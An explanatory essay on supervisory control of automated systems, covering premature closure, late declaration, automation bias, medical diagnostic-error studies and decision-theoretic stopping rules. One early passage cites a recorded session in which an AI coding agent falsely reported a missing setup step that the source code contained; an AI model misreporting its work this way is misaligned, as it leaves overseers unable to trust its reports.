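# Premature Closure and Late Declaration in the Supervision of Automated Systems

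## What supervisors of automated systems have to decide, and the two errors of timing

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it, and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, as do power station operators and, lately, programmers running several AI coding agents at once. The machine does the routine work. The person, whom engineers call the supervisor or the operator, has to decide whether something is wrong, what caused it, whether the machine's proposal is right, and whether there is an emergency. Supervisors can make two errors in the timing of these decisions. Premature closure is treating a question as settled while a worthwhile check remains, and late declaration is continuing to deliberate after the evidence already calls for an announcement that would set others to work.

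The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, according to *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Research Council. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the staff's place between the person and the process. The supervisor therefore sees the process largely through the computer's summary and cannot follow every event at once. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who notices a passenger hurrying towards the closing doors and presses the "door open" button. More elaborate cases involve the same five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result.

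Most of the decisions a supervisor has to make under pressure arise in monitoring and intervening. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) separates the tasks involved: a pilot must detect that the aircraft is departing from what the crew intended, work out why, and find a correction that the system will accept. A pilot can succeed at one of these and still fail at the next. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode used to climb away from an abandoned landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to continue the landing. They knew that the aircraft was hard to control, but they did not find the cause, and the autopilot's design kept them from overriding it by force on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

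Researchers now apply the same theory to software. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) use it to describe developers who run AI coding agents in parallel. The 14 developers they interviewed most often ran three at a time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) uses a recorded session in which an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing when the source code contained it. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it continue. The theory transfers imperfectly because, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, engineers built it for physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether a valve is open. There may be no comparable way to check whether an agent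 has understood a task.

### Consent and exception

Designers can require a supervisor's approval before the machine carries out its suggestion, which is called management by consent, or let the machine go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes within a limited time, which is called management by exception. These correspond to levels five and six on the ten-level scale of automation in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

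Fall detection on the Apple Watch uses both methods. According to Apple, if the watch detects a hard fall and the wearer is still moving, it shows an alert and calls the emergency services only if the wearer chooses to, which is management by consent. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, the watch begins a 30-second countdown and then places the call unless the wearer cancels it, which is management by exception.

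If the supervisor cannot decide, the machine waits under consent but proceeds under exception once the deadline passes. The right choice between them depends on whether a mistaken action or a missing one would do more harm. Exception suits the watch because an unconscious wearer cannot approve a call, and an unnecessary call does little harm.

Pilots' preferences follow a similar pattern. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason, but leaned towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Programmers also seem to move towards management by exception as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises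 a study in which experienced Claude Code users shifted away from approving each step and interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a similar change to the default setting on several subscription plans.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants, is the classic account of why these decisions are hard. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

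When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. But manual skills deteriorate when automation leaves them unused, and operators learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

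The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must intervene at once doesn't get this preparation, and either decides with very little information or spends time gathering more.

Bainbridge notes from earlier research on vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that had an engine failure off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, and the displays made this hard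 to see. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, they were unprepared for the control inputs needed, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with studies, some of which complicate it. In one, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot in abnormal weather and similar conditions outside the aircraft, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation does not weaken every decision, but on this account it makes hard diagnoses rare and removes much of the everyday practice that would prepare someone for them. A supervisor without that practice could plausibly make either error, seizing on the first explanation because they know few ways for the plant to fail, or waiting for certainty because they distrust their out-of-practice judgement. Bainbridge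 concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Believing, closing, declaring and acting

In everyday speech, "deciding what is wrong" can mean several different things. Belief is a matter of degree, so an operator may think a sensor fault is likely or very likely. Closure happens when the operator treats the question as settled and stops looking for evidence or alternatives. A declaration is an explicit statement that a condition holds or that a decision has been made, and it leads other people to act. Action changes the process itself.

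Suppose the operator of a chemical plant sees a reactor's temperature reading climb by six degrees while every other reading stays flat. Either the sensor has drifted or something has partly blocked the cooling line. The operator thinks the sensor is the likelier cause, at perhaps four chances in five, but cuts the feed to the reactor by a third anyway and sends a colleague to read the gauge on the vessel. This operator has acted while keeping the question open. On another night, a different operator sees the same reading and holds the same belief, but closes the question by attributing the rise to the sensor and turns to other work. This operator doesn't touch the controls or make a log entry, so nobody else knows the cause was in doubt.

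Acting before diagnosing is an established technique. Bainbridge writes that where a failure develops slowly enough, operators may be able to "buy time" with manual responses that they have practised until they are automatic. Operators can also declare a problem before they settle on a diagnosis. The first operator could announce a possible loss of cooling and put the emergency crew on standby while the colleague walks to the gauge. The drawback is that other people start responding to the announcement. Apple advises anyone whose watch has made an unnecessary emergency call to stay on the line until a responder answers and then explain, since hanging up would leave the responder with an unexplained call.

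### The two errors

The table below covers the ordinary case, in which a supervisor who declares an answer also stops looking for another. It sorts situations by whether the supervisor had declared an answer or left the question open at a given moment, and by whether that was warranted given what the supervisor could have known then. Roughly, a declaration is warranted once no available check is worth making. Decision theory makes this standard exact.

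| State of the question | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Timely declaration: no remaining check was worth the delay | Premature closure: a worthwhile check remained |
| Still open | Justified waiting: a worthwhile check is under way | Late declaration: waiting has stopped being worthwhile |

Premature closure is closure while further checking was available and worthwhile. Late declaration means declaring after waiting has stopped being worthwhile, or never declaring. A supervisor can move from one cell to another without doing anything. The first operator's waiting is justified while the colleague is walking to the vessel. It is no longer justified once the gauge has confirmed the rise and the operator asks for a third reading while the temperature is still climbing.

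An operator can make both errors in the same episode because they concern different questions. If the cooling line really was blocked, the second operator settled on an explanation for the reading too early, and will therefore be late in declaring a loss of cooling. It is consistent to advise this operator to be less hasty in explaining the reading and to speak up sooner about a possible loss of cooling.

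The outcome of a decision does not show which cell of the table it belongs in. If nine in ten readings like this one come from bad sensors, an operator who always blames the sensor, and never has anyone look at the gauge, will be right nine times in ten. After a month of quiet shifts, that will look like good judgement. But if reading the gauge takes two minutes and a blocked line can wreck the reactor, all ten closures were premature, including the nine that were correct. Another operator may make every check worth making, declare a sensor fault, and be wrong because the gauge had failed as well, but that declaration was warranted. A third may hesitate for half an hour while the blockage clears by itself, and so declare late without any harm resulting. To place a decision in the table, an investigator has to reconstruct what the supervisor could see at the time and weigh the checks that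 remained against the harm that delay could cause.

### Automation bias

A machine's output can itself close a question. Automation bias is the use of that output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave the standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes: people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two kinds of error follow. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. In a commission error, a person inappropriately follows an automated recommendation or announcement. An operator who overlooks a blocked line because no alarm sounded makes an omission error. One who shuts down a healthy reactor on the strength of a false alarm, with a contradicting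 gauge in plain view, makes a commission error. (Olson uses the same words more broadly, for any failure to act and any incorrect control action.)

Authors differ on how much a person must already know for a mistake to count as a commission error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the term only to clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information. Mosier's definition also covers people who never looked for any. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* comes closest to the language of closure when it describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop searching for confirmatory evidence.

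Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always premature closure, however. If the system is usually right and there is no time to check, relying on it may have been justified, which is why the word "inappropriately" matters so much in Mosier's definition. Omission errors are harder to catch as they happen, because the supervisor may never have asked whether anything was wrong. The supervisor takes the absence of alarms to mean that nothing is, and so makes the necessary declaration late or not at all.

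## What premature closure is, and whether it explains errors or only labels them

Most research on premature closure comes from medicine. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 cases in which hospital specialists made a diagnostic error. They found the cases through voluntary reports, quality assurance work and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

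In seven cases nobody was at fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or nearly six per case. Organisational problems such as poor communication contributed to 65% of the errors, and cognitive problems contributed to 74%. The single most common cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

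Because every case in the collection was an error, we cannot tell from these figures how dangerous early closure is. Doctors also stop at their first diagnosis when it is right, and they may do so just as often. Whether stopping was premature or sensible also depends on the burden of looking further, which the definition leaves out.

### Analysts who stopped early

Researchers had already applied the idea to people who search for evidence through a computer. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional intelligence analysts do work that the researchers considered similar in many ways to supervisory control. The analysts had to explain why Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996 and what the consequences were. They had 7 to 30 years' experience, but none in monitoring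 this rocket programme. Each had three to four hours and a searchable database of about 2,000 reports, nine of which the researchers rated as especially informative. The researchers left two analysts out of the results, one who investigated a different satellite loss and one who would not finish without a printer.

Four of the remaining eight analysts relied mainly on some of the nine best reports. On average, they worked for 78 minutes and opened 22 documents, and none made an inaccurate statement in the briefing. The four who relied on weaker reports averaged 32 minutes, seven documents and 1.5 inaccurate statements. Both groups averaged about 11 years' experience. Patterson and colleagues examined nine other explanations, including search skill and knowledge of the subject, and concluded that the main difference was persistence. With only four people in each group, this is suggestive at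 most, and one of the quicker analysts finished in 27 minutes without making an inaccurate statement.

One analyst stopped after 32 minutes and seven documents because the remaining titles led him to expect nothing new. He said in his briefing that the loss of the rocket had ended the scientific programme whose satellites it carried. He never opened later reports in the database that described plans to rebuild the satellites. Stopping early explains this mistake, since reading on would probably have corrected it. Stopping early is a weaker explanation for his other mistake, about why the rocket had swivelled, because he had opened a report that contradicted his account. He was reading it for something else and gave no sign of noticing the conflict.

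Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) use the term "premature closure" cautiously in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, a longer account of the same work, saying that some participants "could be viewed as" having closed too early. Most of the analysts stopped once they could answer each part of the written question. They generally treated the task as a minor briefing, perhaps 10 or 15 minutes for a direct supervisor, and implied that they would check far more for a briefing to the president. If an inaccurate briefing would have done little harm, half an hour may have been enough.

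### Anchoring, confirmation bias and satisficing

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that helps to separate premature closure from errors that resemble it. A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether it has returned. He smokes heavily and has drunk a lot of alcohol. He has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles, shrunken testicles and abnormal blood tests. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, but it is tempting to conclude wrongly that the cancer has returned.

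*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring as setting an estimate inappropriately close to its starting value. A doctor who anchors on cancer may read the whole file but give the later findings too little weight. If the history makes cancer seem 70% likely and the other findings ought to bring that down to 15%, this doctor might lower the estimate only to 50%.

Confirmation bias affects what the doctor looks for and how they interpret what they find. The doctor suspects cancer, so they order a bone scan, take the irregular liver as a sign that the tumour has spread, and pass over the blood vessels on the chest. A doctor can keep searching in this way for hours. In premature closure, the doctor stops searching too soon. They read the history, decide that the cancer has returned, and barely glance at the examination findings and the blood tests.

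Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough, can work well as a way of deciding when to stop. A doctor who accepts the first diagnosis that explains all the main findings will keep looking after considering cancer, because cancer does not explain the blood vessels on the chest. If the doctor instead accepts anything that explains the pain, the search will end at cancer, which is premature closure. Medical writers also use the term "search satisficing", which Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, defines as calling off a search once something turns up. If the lawyer had both diseases, a doctor who stopped after finding the cancer would be right about the cancer but miss the cirrhosis.

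In practice these categories overlap. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) found 28 named biases in 16 articles, and it describes anchoring to early perceptions as one way premature closure happens. Newman-Toker defines the two separately but applies both to a team that kept treating a man for inflamed blood vessels in the brain while his scans worsened, when he had a brain tumour. Anchoring can lead a doctor to close a question, and closing it keeps the doctor from seeing evidence that might have changed the first impression. The two do differ in a measurable way, since closing early should reduce the time someone spends on the rest of the file, but anchoring need not.

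### Timing the readers

Earlier researchers had inferred premature closure from indirect signs, such as incomplete lists of the patient's problems. Al Essa and colleagues set out to measure how long people spend on a case. A misleading finding should shorten that time if it makes people close early, and lengthen it if it leaves them with two competing diagnoses in mind.

The experimenters recruited 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates and gave each 12 written cases drawn from real patients. Each case had three versions. One put a distracting finding (such as the lawyer's prostate cancer) at the beginning, one put it at the end, and one left it out. Every student read four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, the examination and the laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and software recorded the time spent on each. The students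 then typed the most likely diagnosis. Two experts scored it as 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, and counted how often a wrong answer was the one the distracting finding suggested.

| Distracting finding | Mean accuracy | Errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.110 | 0.330 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.168 | 0.302 | 0.463 |

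Both placements lowered accuracy significantly. Only the early placement significantly shortened reading time, by about a twentieth of a second per word, or eight seconds over a case of 150 words. The reduction per word was largest on the examination screen, which contained several of the clues to cirrhosis in the lawyer's case. Al Essa and colleagues believe this is the first direct measurement of premature closure.

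The results don't show that early distractions cause closure and late ones do not. Only the early condition differed significantly from the condition with no distraction, but this doesn't test early against late placement. The mean reading time for late distractions was exactly halfway between the means for the other two conditions. When the researchers compared early and late placement directly, they found no significant difference in accuracy or in errors that matched the distraction.

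The researchers also encouraged quick decisions. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions were the same in all three conditions, so they cannot explain the differences on their own, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have enlarged those differences. The researchers also concede that confirmation bias could shorten reading, if students read the later screens only to verify their first idea.

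The late condition raises a more serious doubt about whether premature closure "underlies" the errors, as the paper's title says. Students who met the distraction at the end had already read most of the case, so the distraction could not have made them skim that part. Yet they gave the diagnosis it suggested almost as often as students who met it at the beginning. Most of the increase in these errors therefore seems to happen without early closure. Al Essa and colleagues analysed errors and reading times separately, so their results don't show whether the students who read fastest were also the ones who made the errors.

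### Norman's objection

Norman (2026) argues in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, that the students' answers are not evidence of bias. He first notes that the distracting finding, though the experimenters included it to mislead, is real evidence, because a man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have it now. The student cannot know that the finding is a distraction and has to consider it along with everything else.

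Norman's next premise is that a rational person revises the probabilities of the possible diagnoses after learning a relevant fact. A computer that applied Bayes' rule to the lawyer's case would also raise the probability of cancer, and Norman reports confirming this by using AI to model such a diagnosis. Since an unbiased reasoner would shift towards the wrong diagnosis, he concludes that the same shift in the students does not show bias.

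Bayes' rule makes the argument easier to examine. For two competing diagnoses, it takes this form:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is with one diagnosis than with the other. Suppose everything except the history of prostate cancer favours cirrhosis over cancer by 12 to 1, and such a history is four times as common in patients whose symptoms come from cancer as in those whose symptoms come from cirrhosis. The odds in favour of cirrhosis then fall to 3 to 1. The probability of cancer has risen from about 8% to 25%, but a reasoner asked for the most likely diagnosis would still answer "cirrhosis".

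A rational shift therefore produces a wrong answer only if the reasoner was already fairly unsure. A student who does not know what the blood vessels on the chest mean might favour cirrhosis by only 2 to 1 on the other evidence. The same history would turn that into 2 to 1 for cancer. Many of the students were probably in this position, since their mean accuracy was only 0.269 even without any distraction. So Norman's argument can explain the fall in accuracy if the students knew too little for the other evidence to outweigh the distraction.

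Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a Bayesian reasoner would reach the same probabilities whether the cancer history came first or last. Norman concedes that his model predicts no difference between the two, and he describes the observed difference as small. The experiment did not establish a clear effect of order, which would have counted against his model.

The reading times are a bigger problem for Norman. His model uses all the data in the case and makes no prediction about reading speed, so it does not explain why students read faster after an early distraction. It could do so if students also had a reason to save time, since a strong clue at the beginning might then make it reasonable to spend less time on the rest. Even in a busy emergency room, though, eight more seconds seems worth spending on findings that could reverse the diagnosis. But the students did not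 know that the experimenters had chosen cases in which a prominent clue was misleading. If such clues are usually right, reading faster after one might do little harm in ordinary practice.

The two sides partly agree. Al Essa and colleagues deny that premature closure is itself a bias and blame the misleading information and doctors' confidence in an early diagnosis. Norman agrees and calls closure "a convenient label" for a process that ends in a wrong diagnosis. He is right that the students' answers alone cannot show that their reasoning was faulty. But the reading times show a change in how the students searched, which might explain some of the errors even if it does not explain most.

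### Judging closure after the event

Outside the laboratory, nobody usually times a doctor's search for a diagnosis, so reviewers have to judge from the record whether the doctor stopped too early. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and choose from a list the biases they saw in each. The physicians were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members one would expect to know the common biases. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

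The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019) describes a similar problem when clinicians grade care from case notes.

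Graber and colleagues knew that all 100 of their cases were errors, which weakens their evidence. A different team might have counted different biases, and might have found fewer without knowing how the cases ended. Premature closure is especially easy to find in hindsight, because anyone who settled on a wrong diagnosis stopped, by definition, before reaching the right one. The label therefore fits almost every such error, whatever caused it.

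Doctors can't easily apply the label in advance either. Dhaliwal (2016) argues in *Premature closure? Not so fast* that it is hard to classify a mental shortcut before taking it, and that a wrong classification may lead to a harmful correction.

To explain a control room operator's error and not just label it "premature closure," an accident investigator, like a medical reviewer, has to show that the operator still had a worthwhile check to make and that it would probably have changed the operator's mind. The rocket study comes closer to this standard than the medical reviews do, because the researchers recorded which documents each analyst opened and could tell which updates each had missed.

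### Lack of knowledge as the cause

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, note that the 2005 study of 100 errors attributed only about 3% of them to gaps in knowledge. They doubt that reviewers can tell afterwards whether an error came from a lack of knowledge or from faulty reasoning. The case record can look the same whether a doctor passed over a clue through careless reasoning or had never learned what it meant.

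To separate the two, they tested 62 trainee hospital doctors in the Netherlands for availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The doctors first assessed cases of certain diseases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like those diseases but were actually different ones. Finally, they saw a series of findings and had up to two seconds per finding to say whether it belonged to a given disease. The researchers used this task to measure how well each doctor knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

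On the four misleading cases, doctors in the more knowledgeable half made an average of 0.35 errors by giving the diagnosis they had just seen, compared with 0.97 in the less knowledgeable half. The two groups hardly differed on the other four cases. The effect of the bias itself was less certain. It raised these errors from 0.61 to 0.97 among the less knowledgeable doctors, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

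Both groups spent slightly longer on the misleading cases, 79.4 seconds against 75.6, so people can evidently be misled without reading any less. The students in the other experiment spent less time on misleading cases, but their bias came from a finding in the current case, while the doctors' came from a previous case. The doctors seem to have noticed that these cases were difficult, but the extra time helped only those who knew enough to use it.

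A second experiment gives stronger evidence that knowledge is a cause, because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 91 doctors in training in Brazil to study diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the doctors listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, then compared their lists with those of experts. A week later, the researchers tried to bias the doctors. Those who had studied the relevant group of diseases had a mean accuracy of 0.40 on the misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group.

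The result suggests that the benefit came from knowledge of the diseases rather than from better reasoning habits. All the doctors practised weighing alternatives during the exercise, but they were protected only on the diseases they had studied. It is more puzzling that the training did not improve accuracy on cases where nobody had tried to bias them (0.36 against 0.41, not a significant difference).

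General experience does not seem to give the same protection. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) found no association between level of training and accuracy on their diagnostic task, although senior doctors surely knew more medicine than students. They took this as a sign that persistence and openness to other diagnoses matter as well. The two groups of Dutch doctors had nearly the same amount of clinical experience, which suggests another possibility, that years of practice are a poor measure of the particular knowledge a case requires. Norman (2016) had already concluded from earlier research that experimenters can induce biases, but that the extent to which biases contribute to real diagnostic errors is not well established.

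Lack of knowledge and premature closure can be parts of the same explanation. A doctor who does not know that spider-shaped blood vessels suggest liver disease has little reason to look further once cancer seems to fit. Similarly, if the chemical plant operator with the rising temperature reading has never learned that a partly blocked cooling line can cause it, a faulty sensor will look like the only explanation, and sending someone to read the gauge will seem pointless. Advice to keep an open mind would not tell this operator what else to consider.

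## When to stop checking, and what time pressure does to the decision

To judge whether an operator stopped checking too early or waited too long, an investigator needs a standard for when to stop. Decision theory provides one based on how likely the fault is, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how much time and effort another check would take.

Suppose first that the operator has to choose now, with no time to check. Call the probability of a fault p. Responding to a fault that does not exist costs C(false alarm), and ignoring a real one costs C(miss). On average, responding then costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and ignoring costs p × C(miss). Responding is the cheaper choice when

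p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. The chemical plant operator's estimate implied about a one-in-five chance of a blocked cooling line, which is twice the threshold. The operator should therefore respond as if the line were blocked, even while believing that it probably is not. Waiting until a fault seems more likely than not means using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

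### What another check is worth

Checking first is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from mistakes by more than the loss from the delay. At p = 0.2, responding at once has an expected loss of 0.8. A gauge that was always right would eliminate this loss, so the operator should read it unless the loss from the delay is greater than 0.8.

Most checks are less reliable. Suppose one detects three out of four faults but also gives a false alarm in one out of four cases without a fault. If it indicates a fault, p rises from 0.2 to 0.43 and the operator responds. If it does not, p falls to 0.08, which is below the threshold, and the operator does nothing. The expected loss from mistakes drops from 0.8 to 0.65, so the check is worth 0.15.

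An operator who starts at even odds would gain nothing from making this check once. A reassuring result would still leave p at 0.25, and the operator would respond anyway. A check has value only if some possible result would change what the operator does. (These sums leave out the extra value of waiting before an act that nobody can undo.)

### Wald's sequential test

Operators usually receive evidence as a series of readings and have to decide after each one whether to take another. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this problem in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories. The operator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the readings (fault against no fault) as they arrive, declares a fault if the product reaches an upper bound, and declares that there is no fault if it drops to a lower one:

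upper bound ≈ (1 − β) / α

lower bound ≈ β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of declaring a fault when there is none, and β is the acceptable chance of missing a real one. The formulas are approximate because a reading can move the product past a bound rather than exactly to it.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the upper bound is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower bound is about 0.105. Suppose the operator starts from even odds and each reading favours one answer by 3 to 1. Two readings that indicate a fault give odds of 9 to 1, which is below 18, so the operator keeps checking. A third gives 27 to 1, and the operator declares a fault. Readings that disagree cancel each other, so a mixed series takes longer. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

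Responding at a probability of 0.1 is compatible with demanding 18 to 1 because the threshold is for an operator who must choose immediately, while Wald's bounds are for one who can keep taking readings. The example also sets α below β, which suits a situation where false alarms are the worse mistake. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should accept more false alarms to avoid misses, and both bounds move down.

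### Why a deadline lowers the bound

Wald's bounds stay fixed because his test allows any number of readings. To see what changes when time is limited, suppose that either mistake carries a loss of 1, that each reading is right three times in four, and that the delay from each reading adds a loss of 0.05. One reading has already indicated a fault, so the odds of a fault are 3 to 1.

When the odds of a fault are 3 to 1 and there is time for only one more reading, the operator should declare a fault without taking it. A contrary result would only bring the odds back to even, where declaring a fault is no worse than the alternative. If there is time for two more readings, the operator should keep checking, because two contrary results could reverse the decision. Taking the second reading only if the first is contrary cuts the chance of a mistake from 25% to about 16%, which is worth the average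 total delay penalty of about 0.07. If the penalty rises to 0.07 per reading, the operator should declare a fault at 3 to 1 even with time for two more.

Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general version of this result that also covers uncertain deadlines. In their model, the decision-maker compares the expected loss from answering now with the expected loss from continuing. As the deadline approaches, the risk of running out of time grows, so the range of beliefs at which continuing is the better choice shrinks. With a fixed deadline, the two bounds of that range move towards each other and finally meet. A fast decision on modest evidence can therefore be correct.

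In Frazier and Yu's simulations, a higher penalty for time also brought the bounds closer together, although their closing discussion states this effect backwards. When the deadline was uncertain, it was best to stop earlier. An operator who expects trouble in roughly 40 minutes should settle for weaker evidence than one who knows it will come in exactly 40.

The proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as a blind guess, since otherwise it might be best to let time run out. It also assumes that the chance of the deadline arriving soon does not fall as time passes. If a danger is greatest in the first ten minutes and then recedes for an hour, an operator who gets through those ten minutes can reasonably ask for more evidence again.

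Frazier and Yu give both mistakes the same cost, so their bounds meet at a probability of 0.5. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fault costs 9, the bounds meet at 0.1 by the same reasoning, provided that missing the deadline costs at least 0.9, the expected cost of choosing at that point. An operator who puts the chance of a fault at 12% should then declare it in the last moments before the deadline. With more time, the operator could be better off taking another reading first.

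In a control room, the deadline may also depend on whether the fault is real, because the reactor will overheat only if the cooling line is blocked. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses a problem of this kind, in which how long a reward stays available depends on whether it is worth having. When only a real fault creates a deadline, each minute without damage is some evidence against the fault.

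### Counting one sensor twice

Wald's multiplication works only if the readings are independent, meaning that they do not share a source of error. Suppose the temperature alarm and the temperature display in the chemical plant both use the same sensor. Either one alone favours a fault by 3 to 1. An operator who counts both gets 9 to 1. A reading from the separate gauge on the vessel then brings the total to 27 to 1, and the operator stops checking.

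The display added no evidence, because it would have agreed with the alarm whether or not the sensor had drifted. The real odds are 9 to 1, short of the required 18 to 1, so the chance of being wrong is one in ten, not the one in 28 the operator believes. If a computer's diagnosis also relies on that sensor, a single reading worth 3 to 1 can look like 27 to 1, which is above the requirement, and the operator may stop before checking the gauge.

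The same mistake can also delay a declaration, because three normal indications from one stuck sensor look like three pieces of evidence that nothing is wrong. When two indicators share only part of their source, the operator should ask how much the second adds to the first. The test is then to compare how often the second would appear with a fault and without one, among cases where the first has appeared.

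### Need for closure

A perfect reasoner would also decide sooner under a deadline, so haste alone does not show that time pressure makes people irrational. A better sign would be ignoring evidence that takes no effort to get, since lowering the bound only justifies ending the search for more. Another would be letting effort already spent affect the bound, which should depend on the time, effort and losses still ahead.

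The main psychological theory of hurried judgement deals with motivation. Kruglanski and Webster's (1996) *Motivated closing of the mind* describes a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, which varies with the person and the circumstances. People with this need tend to reach closure as soon as possible (urgency, or "seizing") and keep it for as long as possible (permanence, or "freezing").

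*The need for closure concept disclosed* (Roets, 2007) reports that time pressure, noise, fatigue and dull tasks all raise the need for closure. The need falls when people are clearly aware of the dangers of deciding too early. People at the far end of the scale, who want to avoid closure, suspend judgement and readily think of alternatives, so they are probably prone to late declaration.

Seizing looks much like deciding with a lower evidence bound, and a supervisor with five minutes left may be right to do it. Freezing is harder to justify. If the second plant operator has blamed the sensor and a colleague then happens to report that the vessel gauge is also high, considering the report takes almost no time or effort. Ignoring it would be reasonable only if changing course were very difficult or disruptive.

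Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments on primacy effects (giving more weight to what one learns first), ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They expected time pressure to strengthen all three effects and fear of being evaluated to weaken them. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three more experiments on primacy, some of which varied how much a mistake would harm the person being judged. Its results strongly confirmed the hypotheses and agreed with the 1983 findings.

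These effects are not necessarily irrational. Someone who stops early because time is short has used mostly early information, which produces a primacy effect. A person with little evidence about a stranger also has to rely more on prior beliefs, including stereotypes, and the resulting judgment is only as good as those beliefs. The findings would count against a lower bound as an explanation if hurried participants had taken in as much information as the others but still gave the later part less weight.

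Studies of negotiation come closer to showing freezing. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (De Dreu, 2003) reports two studies. In the first, negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, hurried negotiators were less likely to give up an unfounded belief that one side could gain only at the other's expense, so they missed agreements that would have served both sides better. De Dreu attributed the effects on information processing to a higher need for closure. But negotiators with less time also have less chance to find out what the other side wants, so the false belief may have survived for lack of evidence against it.

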